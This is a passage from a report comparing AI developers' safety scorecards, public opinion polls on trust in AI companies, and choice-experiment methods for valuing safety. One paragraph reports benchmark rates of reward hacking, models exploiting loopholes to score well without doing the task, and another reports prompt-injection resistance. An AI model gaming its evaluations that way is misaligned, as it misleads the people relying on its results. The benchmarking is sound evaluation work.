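| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | December only |
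| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |

Headlines about ranks and letter grades exaggerate some of these changes and hide others. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but only 0.07 points had separated those two places in December. OpenAI dropped a letter grade because its score fell by 0.03 points. DeepSeek lost more points than xAI but fell one place, while xAI fell three.

The average score of the eight companies graded both times fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Some of the drop may reflect changes in the grading rather than worse conduct, since two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added incidents and military use to the current harms domain.

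### Scorecards built differently

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish a narrower scorecard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the water they use, with one point for each of 100 indicators. Companies can submit a report on themselves, and the researchers write one for those that don't. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025; according to the paper, the scores were final before then.

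IBM came first with 95 points and was in the top group with two other suppliers to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs. None of the three is in the AI Safety Index, which selects companies for their capability. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI were at the bottom with an average of 15.

Seven of these companies also appeared in the AI Safety Index that same month. If Wan and colleagues list the middle group in order of merit, the two rankings compare as follows:

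| Developer | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 2 |
| xAI | 4 | 7 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 6 |

The two rankings order 5 of the 21 pairs of companies differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of (16 − 5) ÷ 21, or 0.52. Two unrelated rankings of seven companies would agree at least this well about 7 per cent of the time. Three of the five disagreements involve xAI. Against the July 2026 grades, which also include Mistral, tau rises to 0.64, and chance would produce a value at least that high less than 2 per cent of the time. The two scorecards therefore have something in common, but both reward publication, so part of their agreement may come from counting the same documents.

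A third scorecard tests the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan runs on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The published rates were 0.8 per cent for an OpenAI model, 4.1 per cent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tau between this ranking of the four developers and the July index's is only 0.33, and a random ranking would agree with the index at least that closely 38 per cent of the time.

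Google ranks very differently on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures resistance to prompt injection, the hiding of malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Two Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Some of the difference between the two tests may come from the models, since Flash is a separate line from Gemini 4. But a company whose agents read incoming email and one whose agents write software could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about Google from the same tracker. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in safety testing and is developing benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open model did worst on prompt injection. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

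Other scorecards grade developers' promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) compared companies' public conduct with eight commitments from 2023 and ranked OpenAI first, with 83 per cent. The non-profit SaferAI rates published safety frameworks. Its ratings are a poor independent check on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, because the index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though the index's reviewers set the grades.

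### Three sources of disagreement

Investors have had this problem with company sustainability ratings for longer. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings. Differences in how the agencies assessed the same quality (*measurement*) accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, differences in which qualities they included (*scope*) for 38 per cent, and differences in how much each quality counted (*weight*) for only 6 per cent.

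All of these occur among AI scorecards.

- **Scope.** The Transparency Index has separate indicators for energy, water and the pay of data workers, which the AI Safety Index leaves out. The AI Safety Index asks for a strategy against existential risk. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* goes further afield. It checks 1,002 large American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, for nine kinds of AI disclosure that include staff training and effects on jobs. Just Capital sells companies a product that compares their reporting with that of their peers.
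- **Measurement.** Both indexes cover whistleblowing. Wan and colleagues ask whether a company discloses a protection policy, while the AI Safety Index also judges the policy's quality and how the company has treated people who spoke out. Meta's written policy did reasonably well with the institute's reviewers, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.
- **Weight.** Whistleblower protection is 1 of 100 points in the Transparency Index. It takes up three of the four governance indicators in the AI Safety Index, so if reviewers weighted indicators equally it would make up three-quarters of one-sixth, or 12.5 per cent, of the score.

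The reweighting exercise above suggests that domain weights matter relatively little for AI as well. When current harms make up half the score, the ranking still has a tau of 0.83 with the equal-weights ranking, well above the 0.52 between the two indexes. The exercise covers only the weights between domains, because nobody outside the panel knows the weights within them.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect among professional raters, in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the AI Safety Index, which could mean it is better in nearly every domain or that reviewers' general opinion of it influenced their grades. Publishing each reviewer's grades would help separate the two explanations.

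### Documents and conduct

The AI Safety Index mostly grades what companies do and publish, rather than how their models behave. Only four of its 37 indicators are benchmark results. If domains were weighted equally, and indicators were weighted equally within each domain, those four would make up four-ninths of one domain's score, or about 7 per cent of the overall score. One reviewer described passing such benchmarks as basic functionality, and the institute that publishes the index calls them a floor that probably understates real harm.

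The difference between published policy and practice affects some companies more than others. Meta and xAI do better in the five other domains than on current harms, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai do better on current harms. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than expected, but neither Alibaba nor Z.ai has published a safety framework. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge these companies purely by Western publication habits. It also concedes that it often can't tell whether a company is careless or merely secretive. It cannot verify companies' claims, and it did not try to assess their spending on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues did grade companies on weight security and gave 11 of 16 a zero, but those zeros could also reflect either carelessness or secrecy.

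A careful but secretive company therefore gets a low grade. Customers may not mind the secrecy, but it is itself a fault to regulators, who need evidence.

Military use is the clearest example of how much the reviewers' discretion matters. Several of the nine companies seek defence work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements". Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, finds it contradictory that the top-ranked company faces questions about whether its technology helped to target a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he does not know how the system was used, but that even this use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic's grade for current harms nonetheless rose from C+ to B− after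 the institute added military use to that domain. Readers who judge safety mainly by limits on military use will need to look beyond the overall grade.

### The questionnaire

The five companies that answered the institute's questions in 2026 took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Answering could raise a company's grades directly, because it is one of the ten indicators in information sharing, and indirectly, because the answers supply evidence for other domains, especially governance.

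The first effect is small. If all indicators and domains count equally, one of ten indicators in one of six domains is a sixtieth of the total, so it can add at most about 0.07 points. That could still change a letter grade, since xAI scored 0.65 and a D− starts at 0.7.

The second effect is harder to isolate, but two companies changed their behaviour between editions. Meta answered for the first time and gained 0.22, with its largest improvement in information sharing, from D− to D+. It had also published a fuller safety framework in the meantime, so the gain could have come from either its answers or the framework. xAI stopped answering and lost 0.52, but its fall more likely came from whatever lowered the grades of the other weak companies. DeepSeek, which answered neither time, lost slightly more than xAI, and Z.ai, which answered both times, fell from a D to an F on governance, exactly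 as xAI did.

A company's effort also affects its Transparency Index score. According to Wan and colleagues, companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Anthropic is an exception. The researchers had to write its report, yet they say Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more.

### The graders' own views

The institute also campaigns for limits on the companies it assesses. It helped to organise the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. The website that carries *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's release on the third edition of its scorecard, also advertises a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios' *AI companies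 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has warned about it for years, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for regulation.

These views probably affect the level of the grades more than the order of the companies. A panel of optimists might have given Anthropic a B for existential safety instead of a D+, but leaving that domain out doesn't change the equal-weights order. An opinion about one company would distort the ranking more. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

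Mistral, which came last, objects to the method instead. It told Axios that businesses can build their own safety controls into its models because it releases the weights, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The point about controls is fair for customers with the skill to add them, but weaker as a defence of Mistral's overall record. A company can release weights without disclosing how it works, and Mistral lost 37 points in the Transparency Index in a year, more than any other company that Wan and colleagues compare with 2024. Gray Swan also found open models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, which matters to customers who install one without modifying it.

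### Whether grades change choices

People who run AI scorecards mostly offer evidence of how developers react, not how customers do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. In an interview for *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), he cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of improvement. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and publishing a policy is among the easiest changes a company can make.

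The Transparency Index covers more years, and its results are mixed. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies for reports and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the average fell to about 41. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan and colleagues explain that they had made several indicators harder to satisfy, which accounts for some of the fall. But some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped reporting its training compute and energy use. Wan and colleagues also say that European and American lawmakers drew on the first edition when drafting transparency rules, so a scorecard could influence legislation even if few customers read it.

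Restaurants and hospitals offer better evidence of how grades affect the public's choices. Tegmark compares AI companies with sandwich shops, which need a health inspection before they can open. Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then improved and that customers responded to the grades, raising revenue by about 6 per cent at restaurants with an A. It also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

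*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) overturned that last figure. It showed that a large salmonella outbreak had raised illness across southern California just before the grades were introduced, and that illness then fell by as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. So customers may well respond to a grade without it making them safer.

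Public grades for heart surgery harmed sicker patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published death rates after bypass operations in the early 1990s, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients there with those in other states. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, as report cards should encourage. But surgeons also shifted towards operating on healthier patients, apparently because doctors know more about a patient's risk than the statistical adjustment can capture. Treatment became more expensive, and sicker patients did worse. Few patients seem to have used the figures. When Schneider and Epstein (1998) surveyed Pennsylvanians who had undergone heart surgery, only 12 per cent had known about the state's guide beforehand.

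Restaurant grades had several advantages that AI scorecards lack. Customers saw them at the door, while they could still go elsewhere, but a chatbot user would have to look up the AI Safety Index. Inspectors went into the kitchen, whereas the institute's reviewers rely largely on what developers publish. A diner who ignores a C risks getting ill, while much of the harm the index tries to prevent would fall on people other than the customer. The institute's grades are also too low to recommend any developer in absolute terms. The highest grade is a C+, so a company that needs a model will still buy one and must decide whether a C+ is worth paying more for than a C.

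The hospital results suggest that if customers started to use the grades, developers might protect their reputations by avoiding tests that could go badly, much as surgeons could protect their figures by avoiding difficult patients. The AI Safety Index partly guards against this by marking companies down for missing tests. That pressure disappears when nobody runs the test, as with trials of how much a flagship model helps people to cause harm. A developer that ran one would risk an alarming result, while its competitors would lose nothing by comparison.

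## How the public ranks developers in opinion polls

Most people who answer polls about AI developers distrust the industry as a whole. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025, and only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI (Anthropic, 2026). No other institution in the survey scored lower. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

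Polls that name individual companies give conflicting results. In a survey that ended on 3 March 2026, Anthropic had the 15th-best reputation among 100 prominent companies in America. Two months later, the share of voters with a negative view of Anthropic exceeded the share with a positive view by at least 20 percentage points.

### Different questions, different leaders

The question closest to safety came from co/efficient, a political polling firm that contacted 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline on 2–4 May 2026. It asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or X/xAI. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), 59 per cent chose none of the eight or were unsure. Google led with 10 per cent, and the other seven shared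 the remaining 31 per cent. "Responsibly" is also a broad word, and many voters were probably not thinking about pandemics or stolen model weights, since 34 per cent mentioned job loss and 32 per cent misinformation when they described how AI could help or harm them.

The Axios Harris Poll 100 measures corporate reputation, which is broader still. In December 2025, the Harris Poll asked 6,226 Americans which companies had the best and worst reputations. Between 13 February and 3 March, it surveyed 18,523 people about the 100 most visible companies (Axios, 2026). Each person rated a few companies that they said they knew at least somewhat, and each company's score rests on about 325 raters. Axios says that people rated three companies on seven qualities, whereas The Harris Poll (2026) says two companies on six. The qualities include trust and character, but also business trajectory and relevance.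 In the results, published in May, the pet supplies retailer Chewy came first, Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). Giles (2026), in *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?*, notes that Google's parent, Alphabet, received a "very good" score, while people thought less of Meta and X.

Satisfaction surveys measure what users think of a product. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) surveyed 2,711 American adults for its first scores of AI platforms, on a scale from 0 to 100. In ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026), Google's Gemini leads with 76, followed by Microsoft's Copilot at 74, Claude and ChatGPT both at 73, and Grok and Perplexity both at 71. The report found that 44 per cent of adults had recently used any AI platform, which would leave about 1,200 people rating the six platforms between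 them. The five-point spread is therefore weak evidence of a real order, especially for the less popular products. ACSI names reliability and trust in data security as the strongest drivers of satisfaction. Both are among the things people call safety, though users can hardly judge data security.

YouGov's British figures show how far the answers to two questions can differ, even when the same firm asks both in the same country. YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings report 2026* (2026) gives the share of AI users who name each tool as the one they most like using. Insurance Business' *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* gives YouGov's satisfaction scores, which are the share of a tool's current and former users who are happy with it minus the share who are unhappy.

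| Tool | Prefer it to all others | Net satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0% | 46.0 |
| Alexa | 12.7% | 42.6 |
| Copilot | 11.6% | 37.2 |
| Gemini | 11.3% | 46.5 |
| Claude | 4.3% | 56.2 |

Claude comes last of these five on preference and first on satisfaction. Few people would prefer a tool they have never tried, so the preference question favours products with many users. The satisfaction question may favour a product with fewer users who deliberately sought it out. The satisfaction interviews took place between March and July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* (2026). That period included several months of news about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, but the question did not ask about the company's conduct.

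In the United States, YouGov also asks whether each tool gives accurate information. Its *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) again covers February to July, and includes people who had used generative AI in the previous 30 days. ChatGPT leads on preference with 33.7 per cent, ahead of Gemini with 18.2 and Claude with 6.1. It also leads on accuracy, with a net score of 30.3, against 25.3 for Gemini and 14.4 for Claude.

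Most of these organisations benefit if companies believe that public trust affects their business. Harris, YouGov and ACSI sell research on reputation or customer satisfaction, and Veleonis advises executives on public opinion.

### Voters who choose nobody

The 59 per cent in co/efficient's poll combines voters who rejected all eight companies with voters who did not know. Only the first group made a judgement about safety, so the combined figure may make distrust look more deliberate than it is.

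These voters were willing to name companies on other questions in the same poll. Fifty-four per cent chose Google as the company they trusted for online search, and 34 per cent chose Apple for phone privacy. They use search engines every day and can tell whether the results are any good.

Google's lead would have been much larger if the poll had left out the "none" and "unsure" options. If the 59 per cent who chose those options had instead guessed in proportion to how many Americans have heard of each company, based on a California Institute of Technology (Caltech) survey that March, Google would have gained about 9 points, Anthropic 5 and xAI 1. That would have raised Google's total from 10 to 19 per cent without anyone learning anything about its safety practices.

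### Who has heard of the company

Awareness figures depend on which companies people say they have heard of. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, describe how the Caltech survey checked those claims. Between 13 and 20 March 2026, YouGov showed 2,187 registered voters a list of ten real technology companies and an invented one, Moros, and asked which they had heard of. Anyone who ticked Moros was guessing, careless or mistaken.

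Only 1.8 per cent did so. If people who don't know a real company also tick it 1.8 per cent of the time, a simple correction gives the share who really know it:

real awareness = (claimed awareness − 1.8%) ÷ (1 − 0.018)

Correcting for people who claim to recognise invented company names reduces measured awareness of Anthropic from 47 to 46 per cent and of xAI from 15 to 13 per cent, a proportionally larger drop. The correction assumes that people are no more likely to falsely claim to recognise a real name than an invented one. That may be too generous, because "Anthropic" resembles words that people have met elsewhere. The correction also cannot separate people who know what a company does from those who once saw its name in a headline.

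| Company | Claimed awareness |
|---|---|
| Google | 96% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Anthropic | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 42% |
| xAI | 15% |
| Moros (invented) | 1.8% |

The name a poll uses for a developer also matters. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51 per cent of 1,690 adults had heard of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)". Far more people know Musk or his chatbot than know the company that makes it, so polls about xAI and Grok may get answers from quite different people.

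People who have heard of a company may also have no opinion of it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents tracking data from Morning Consult, a firm that sells such data to brands. Morning Consult asks American adults whether they trust each brand "to do the right thing", with "don't know" as an option. The table below groups the answers from March and April 2026 into trust and distrust. The trust figure for xAI is the percentage left after subtracting its other answers from 100%.

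| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | 72% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | 56% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | 50% |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −2 | 45% |

The same interviews produce three different rankings, depending on how trust is measured. Meta and Google tie for first by the share of people who trust them, and Anthropic is fourth. Google is far ahead on net trust, and the next three are almost level. Anthropic moves up to second if only people with an opinion are counted. YouGov's accuracy scores change in a similar way. Counting only people who have heard of each chatbot raises Claude's score from 14.4 to 24.3 and ChatGPT's from 30.3 to about 32, which halves the gap between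 them.

Leaving out people who don't know a company changes who rates it. Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than people with no education beyond high school. The Harris Poll weights its raters to match the adult population, which corrects for having too many Democrats or graduates among them. But Republicans who have heard of Anthropic may like technology more than Republicans who haven't, and weighting cannot correct for that.

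Caliber, which sells reputation tracking, interviewed 1,177 Americans in September 2025 for *Few People Trust AI* and scored companies on trust and liking among people who knew them. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, came top with 81, and Meta came last of the large companies with 61. Caliber concluded that "smaller players are more trusted". But fewer than one in ten respondents had heard of Cohere's model, Command, and many of them may have known it because they worked with it, so Cohere's score is weak evidence of how the rest of the public would rate it.

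The familiarity filter probably explains part of Anthropic's fall from a good reputation in March to a negative image in May. Harris asked only people who knew the company, while co/efficient polled registered voters in general, 60 per cent of whom rarely or never used AI. Timing may also have mattered. If Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department became public on 27 February, as Savine dates it, 14 of the 19 days of Harris's fieldwork came before it and all of co/efficient's came after. These differences may not fully explain the fall, because Morning Consult also found more trust than distrust of Anthropic among all adults in March and April. People may give milder answers when asked about a company doing the right thing, with an easy way to decline, than when asked whether they like the company.

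### Liking, leaders and party

People who know a company may still rate its safety by how much they like it (the halo effect described earlier). In co/efficient's poll, positive views of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft exceeded negative ones by 20 points on average, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI all had net negative ratings. Google's narrow lead on responsible AI may therefore owe more to its search engine than to anything Google DeepMind does.

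The effect can also work against a company. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reports that people trusted Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI more than Meta, ByteDance and X, and attributes this to disenchantment with social media. A person who thinks Meta handled teenagers' data badly on Instagram has some reason to expect similar behaviour from its chatbot. But her evidence is about the company's character rather than its AI models, and she would give the same answer if Meta's testing were the best in the industry.

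A halo effect is easier to see when a rating changes but the product has not. Tesla fell from 8th place in the Axios Harris ranking in 2021 to 95th in 2025, and Axios (2025) linked the fall to Elon Musk's political activity. Republicans rated his companies more favourably than Democrats did. Musk also runs xAI, whose net trust fell by 5.5 points in the year to April 2026, more than that of any other leading AI brand in Laughlin's report. However, the poll does not separate people who distrusted xAI because of Musk's politics from those who had read about Grok's sexual images of children, and only the second group's reason concerned safety.

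Opinions of leaders are a poor guide to opinions of their companies. In co/efficient's poll, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had a net rating of −33, OpenAI's Sam Altman −51 and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg −66. A CNBC/Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 gave nearly the opposite order. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, 75 per cent did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI, against about 70 per cent for Altman and Zuckerberg. The figure for Google's Sundar Pichai was also 75 per cent, although Google ranks first among companies in both the co/efficient and Morning Consult polls. Young people may well differ from older voters, but Amodei and Pichai are also probably less famous than Zuckerberg, and some respondents may have said they didn't trust a leader because they didn't know who he was.

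In the United States, a company's rating increasingly depends on the rater's party. Republicans' reputation score for OpenAI was 1 point higher than Democrats' in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) found a difference of about the same size between OpenAI (71.8) and Meta (59.6) in the whole population. OpenAI ranked 68th in both years, so its overall rank did not reflect the growing partisan gap. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X are also widening. Since members of both parties were rating the same company, OpenAI's safety practices cannot explain the gap in its scores.

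The partisan gap could still reflect a real disagreement about what matters. The Harris Poll reports that Democrats expect more job losses from AI and have less confidence that technology companies will develop it responsibly. It attributes Republicans' greater trust partly to the Trump administration's support for the industry. The reputation score can't show whether a Democrat marks OpenAI down for its effect on employment, which is a criterion the expert index doesn't cover, or out of political loyalty, because its executives are close to the president.

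Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, but this is weak evidence that its reputation for safety appeals to both parties. It was the company's first year in the poll (Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The sample is also small. If about 110 of Anthropic's 325 raters came from each party, and individual scores typically varied by 20 points, the margin of error on the gap would be about 5 points. On those assumptions, the true gap could be anywhere from 6 points in the Republicans' favour to 4 in the Democrats', whereas OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to be chance. Most of the interviews also took place before the Trump administration publicly turned against Anthropic.

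Party matters much less in Britain. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 per cent of Britons have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, with only modest differences between parties' supporters. Opinion differs widely by AI use, with 34 per cent of daily users unfavourable, against 76 per cent of people who don't use AI.

### The public's order and the experts'

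Among the companies these polls cover, the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The table below uses Kendall's tau to compare that order with four orders from the polls. The last column gives the chance that a random order would agree with the index at least as well as the poll's order does. YouGov gives no preference figures for Meta and xAI, so their places are based on the assumption that it lists them in order of preference.

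| What people said | Public's order | Tau | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net trust, all adults (US) | Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI | 0.33 | 23% |
| Trust, people with an opinion (US) | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI | 0.60 | 7% |
| Satisfaction with the tool (UK) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI | 0.60 | 12% |
| Preferred tool (US) | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | 0.60 | 12% |

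All four rankings agree with the experts' ranking to some extent, but none closely enough to rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level. With six companies, that would require a ranking to differ from the experts' on no more than two of the 15 pairs. The Axios Harris results add almost no evidence, because although they put Anthropic above OpenAI, as the experts do, two unrelated rankings would agree on the order of two companies half the time.

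The agreement also comes mostly from the bottom of the list. Among people with an opinion, the public ranks 12 of the 15 pairs of companies in the same order as the experts, and 8 of those 12 pairs compare one of the four leading companies with xAI or DeepSeek. For the four leaders alone, tau falls back to 0.33. The public and the experts may also have different reasons for ranking xAI and DeepSeek low. Americans may distrust xAI because of Musk and DeepSeek because it is Chinese, while the experts marked both down for their lack of published safety work.

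The preference question is a useful check because it does not mention trust or safety. People who named their favourite chatbot came as close to the experts' order as people who said whom they trusted. The match on trust is therefore no evidence that the public can recognise good safety practice. Rich developers can afford both popular products and safety work, so a ranking by popularity will resemble the experts' ranking to some degree anyway.

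The public and the experts disagree most consistently about Google. Every ranking in the table places it above at least one company that the experts grade higher, and it comes first on both trust measures. However, the polls name Google or Gemini, while the experts grade Google DeepMind. People who trust Google for search and maps have not necessarily formed a view of the laboratory that trains its models.

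### Answers without evidence or consequences

Most people say they know too little to judge safety when a poll makes that answer easy to give. In June 2026, Verasight asked American adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic. Thirty per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic, while 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Many of those who did choose presumably had little information either.

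Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their industry. Only 9 per cent of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to help the companies and 33 per cent were unsure. The public thus seems to treat such proposals as weak evidence that a company is responsible. People who discount every company's statements equally cannot use those statements to rank one company above another.

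Respondents can also answer a trust question without having to act on their answer. Someone who says she trusts Google most does not have to switch to Gemini, pay more for it or give up a tool she prefers, and she loses nothing if she is wrong. She can use her answer to express annoyance with billionaires or support for a party. Laughlin's figures suggest that opinion and behaviour are only loosely connected. Average net trust in ten AI brands fell from about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026, while the share of Americans who said they used chatbots continued to rise.

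In the British poll, people who use AI less think worse of AI companies. This fits the prediction that people avoid developers they distrust, but it fits equally well with people growing to like a product by using it, or with enthusiasts being more likely both to use AI and to approve of the companies that make it. A poll taken at a single time cannot separate these explanations. Its questions were also about AI companies in general, so it cannot show whether anyone switched from one developer to another.

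## What choice experiments show about the value people put on safety

Two people can both tell a pollster that safety, price, accuracy and privacy are very important, even if one would pay fifty times as much as the other for a safer product. Choice experiments reveal this difference by asking participants to pick from two or more versions of a product, where more safety often means a higher price or a less capable model. Economists usually call the design a discrete choice experiment, while marketing researchers and political scientists call it a conjoint experiment. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists uses that include pricing products, comparing medical treatments and studying attitudes to immigrants and election candidates.

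The design also removes the main difficulty of real decisions about AI, which is judging whether a product is safe. When a researcher states that a chatbot has passed an outside safety test, participants can take it as given. The experiment therefore measures how much people value safety they don't have to verify. They would probably pay less if the only evidence were the developer's own claim.

### From choices to a price

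A typical experiment has five steps.

1. **Features and levels.** The researcher decides which features might matter and what values each can take. For a chatbot these could be the monthly price ($20, $24 or $32), the share of test tasks it completes (70 or 80 per cent) and outside safety testing (yes or no).
2. **Choice sets.** A computer combines the levels, usually at random, into pairs of chatbots. Each participant chooses from perhaps six to twelve pairs, sometimes with the option of taking neither. Safe chatbots are no more likely than unsafe ones to be capable, so the overlap that makes sales figures so hard to interpret disappears.
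3. **Utility.** The *random utility model* assumes that each option has some value to the participant, called its utility, and that she picks the option with the most. One part of this utility, *V*, depends on the listed features. The rest is random as far as the researcher can tell, and covers things like mood or a misread line.
4. **Choice probability.** Under a standard assumption about the random part, the chance of choosing A over B follows the *logit* formula below. A computer program then finds the coefficients that best fit the choices people made.
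5. **Willingness to pay.** Dividing the safety coefficient by the price coefficient and reversing the sign turns the value of safety into money.

In symbols:

V = a × capability + s × safety + p × price

P(A) = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

willingness to pay for safety = −s ÷ p

Suppose an experiment gives coefficients of 0.04 for each percentage point of capability, 0.6 for outside testing and −0.05 for each dollar of the monthly price. A chatbot called Elm completes 80 per cent of the test tasks, has had no outside testing and costs $20 a month. Its *V* is 0.04 × 80 − 0.05 × 20, or 2.2. Its competitor, Cedar, completes 70 per cent of the tasks.

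| Cedar's testing | Cedar's price | Cedar's *V* | Share choosing Cedar over Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Outside testing | $20 | 2.4 | 55% |
| Outside testing | $24 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Outside testing | $32 | 1.8 | 40% |

Willingness to pay for testing is −0.6 ÷ −0.05, or $12 a month. If Cedar adds testing and raises its price by $12, its share therefore returns to the 40 per cent it had before, as the last row shows. To split the market evenly, Cedar can charge only $4 more than Elm, because testing also has to make up for Cedar's weaker performance.

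The $12 figure assumes that people are sure the testing took place. If a developer's announcement raised a customer's confidence in this from 30 to 70 per cent, she would pay about $4.80 more for its chatbot, which is 40 per cent of $12.

Dividing one estimate by another can also make the result very uncertain. If the price coefficient could plausibly lie between −0.03 and −0.07, the same safety coefficient implies a willingness to pay of between $8.60 and $20. The coefficients have no natural unit, and they all shrink when participants choose more erratically, so a low safety coefficient in one country may reflect careless answers rather than indifference to safety. Dividing by the price coefficient corrects for this because carelessness shrinks both coefficients by the same proportion.

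### Average effects and majorities

Conjoint studies often report an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) instead of a price. The AMCE is the change in an option's chance of being chosen when one feature changes from a reference level to another, averaged over the combinations of other features in the experiment. If people choose 52 per cent of the tested chatbots they see and 48 per cent of the untested ones, the AMCE of testing is 4 percentage points.

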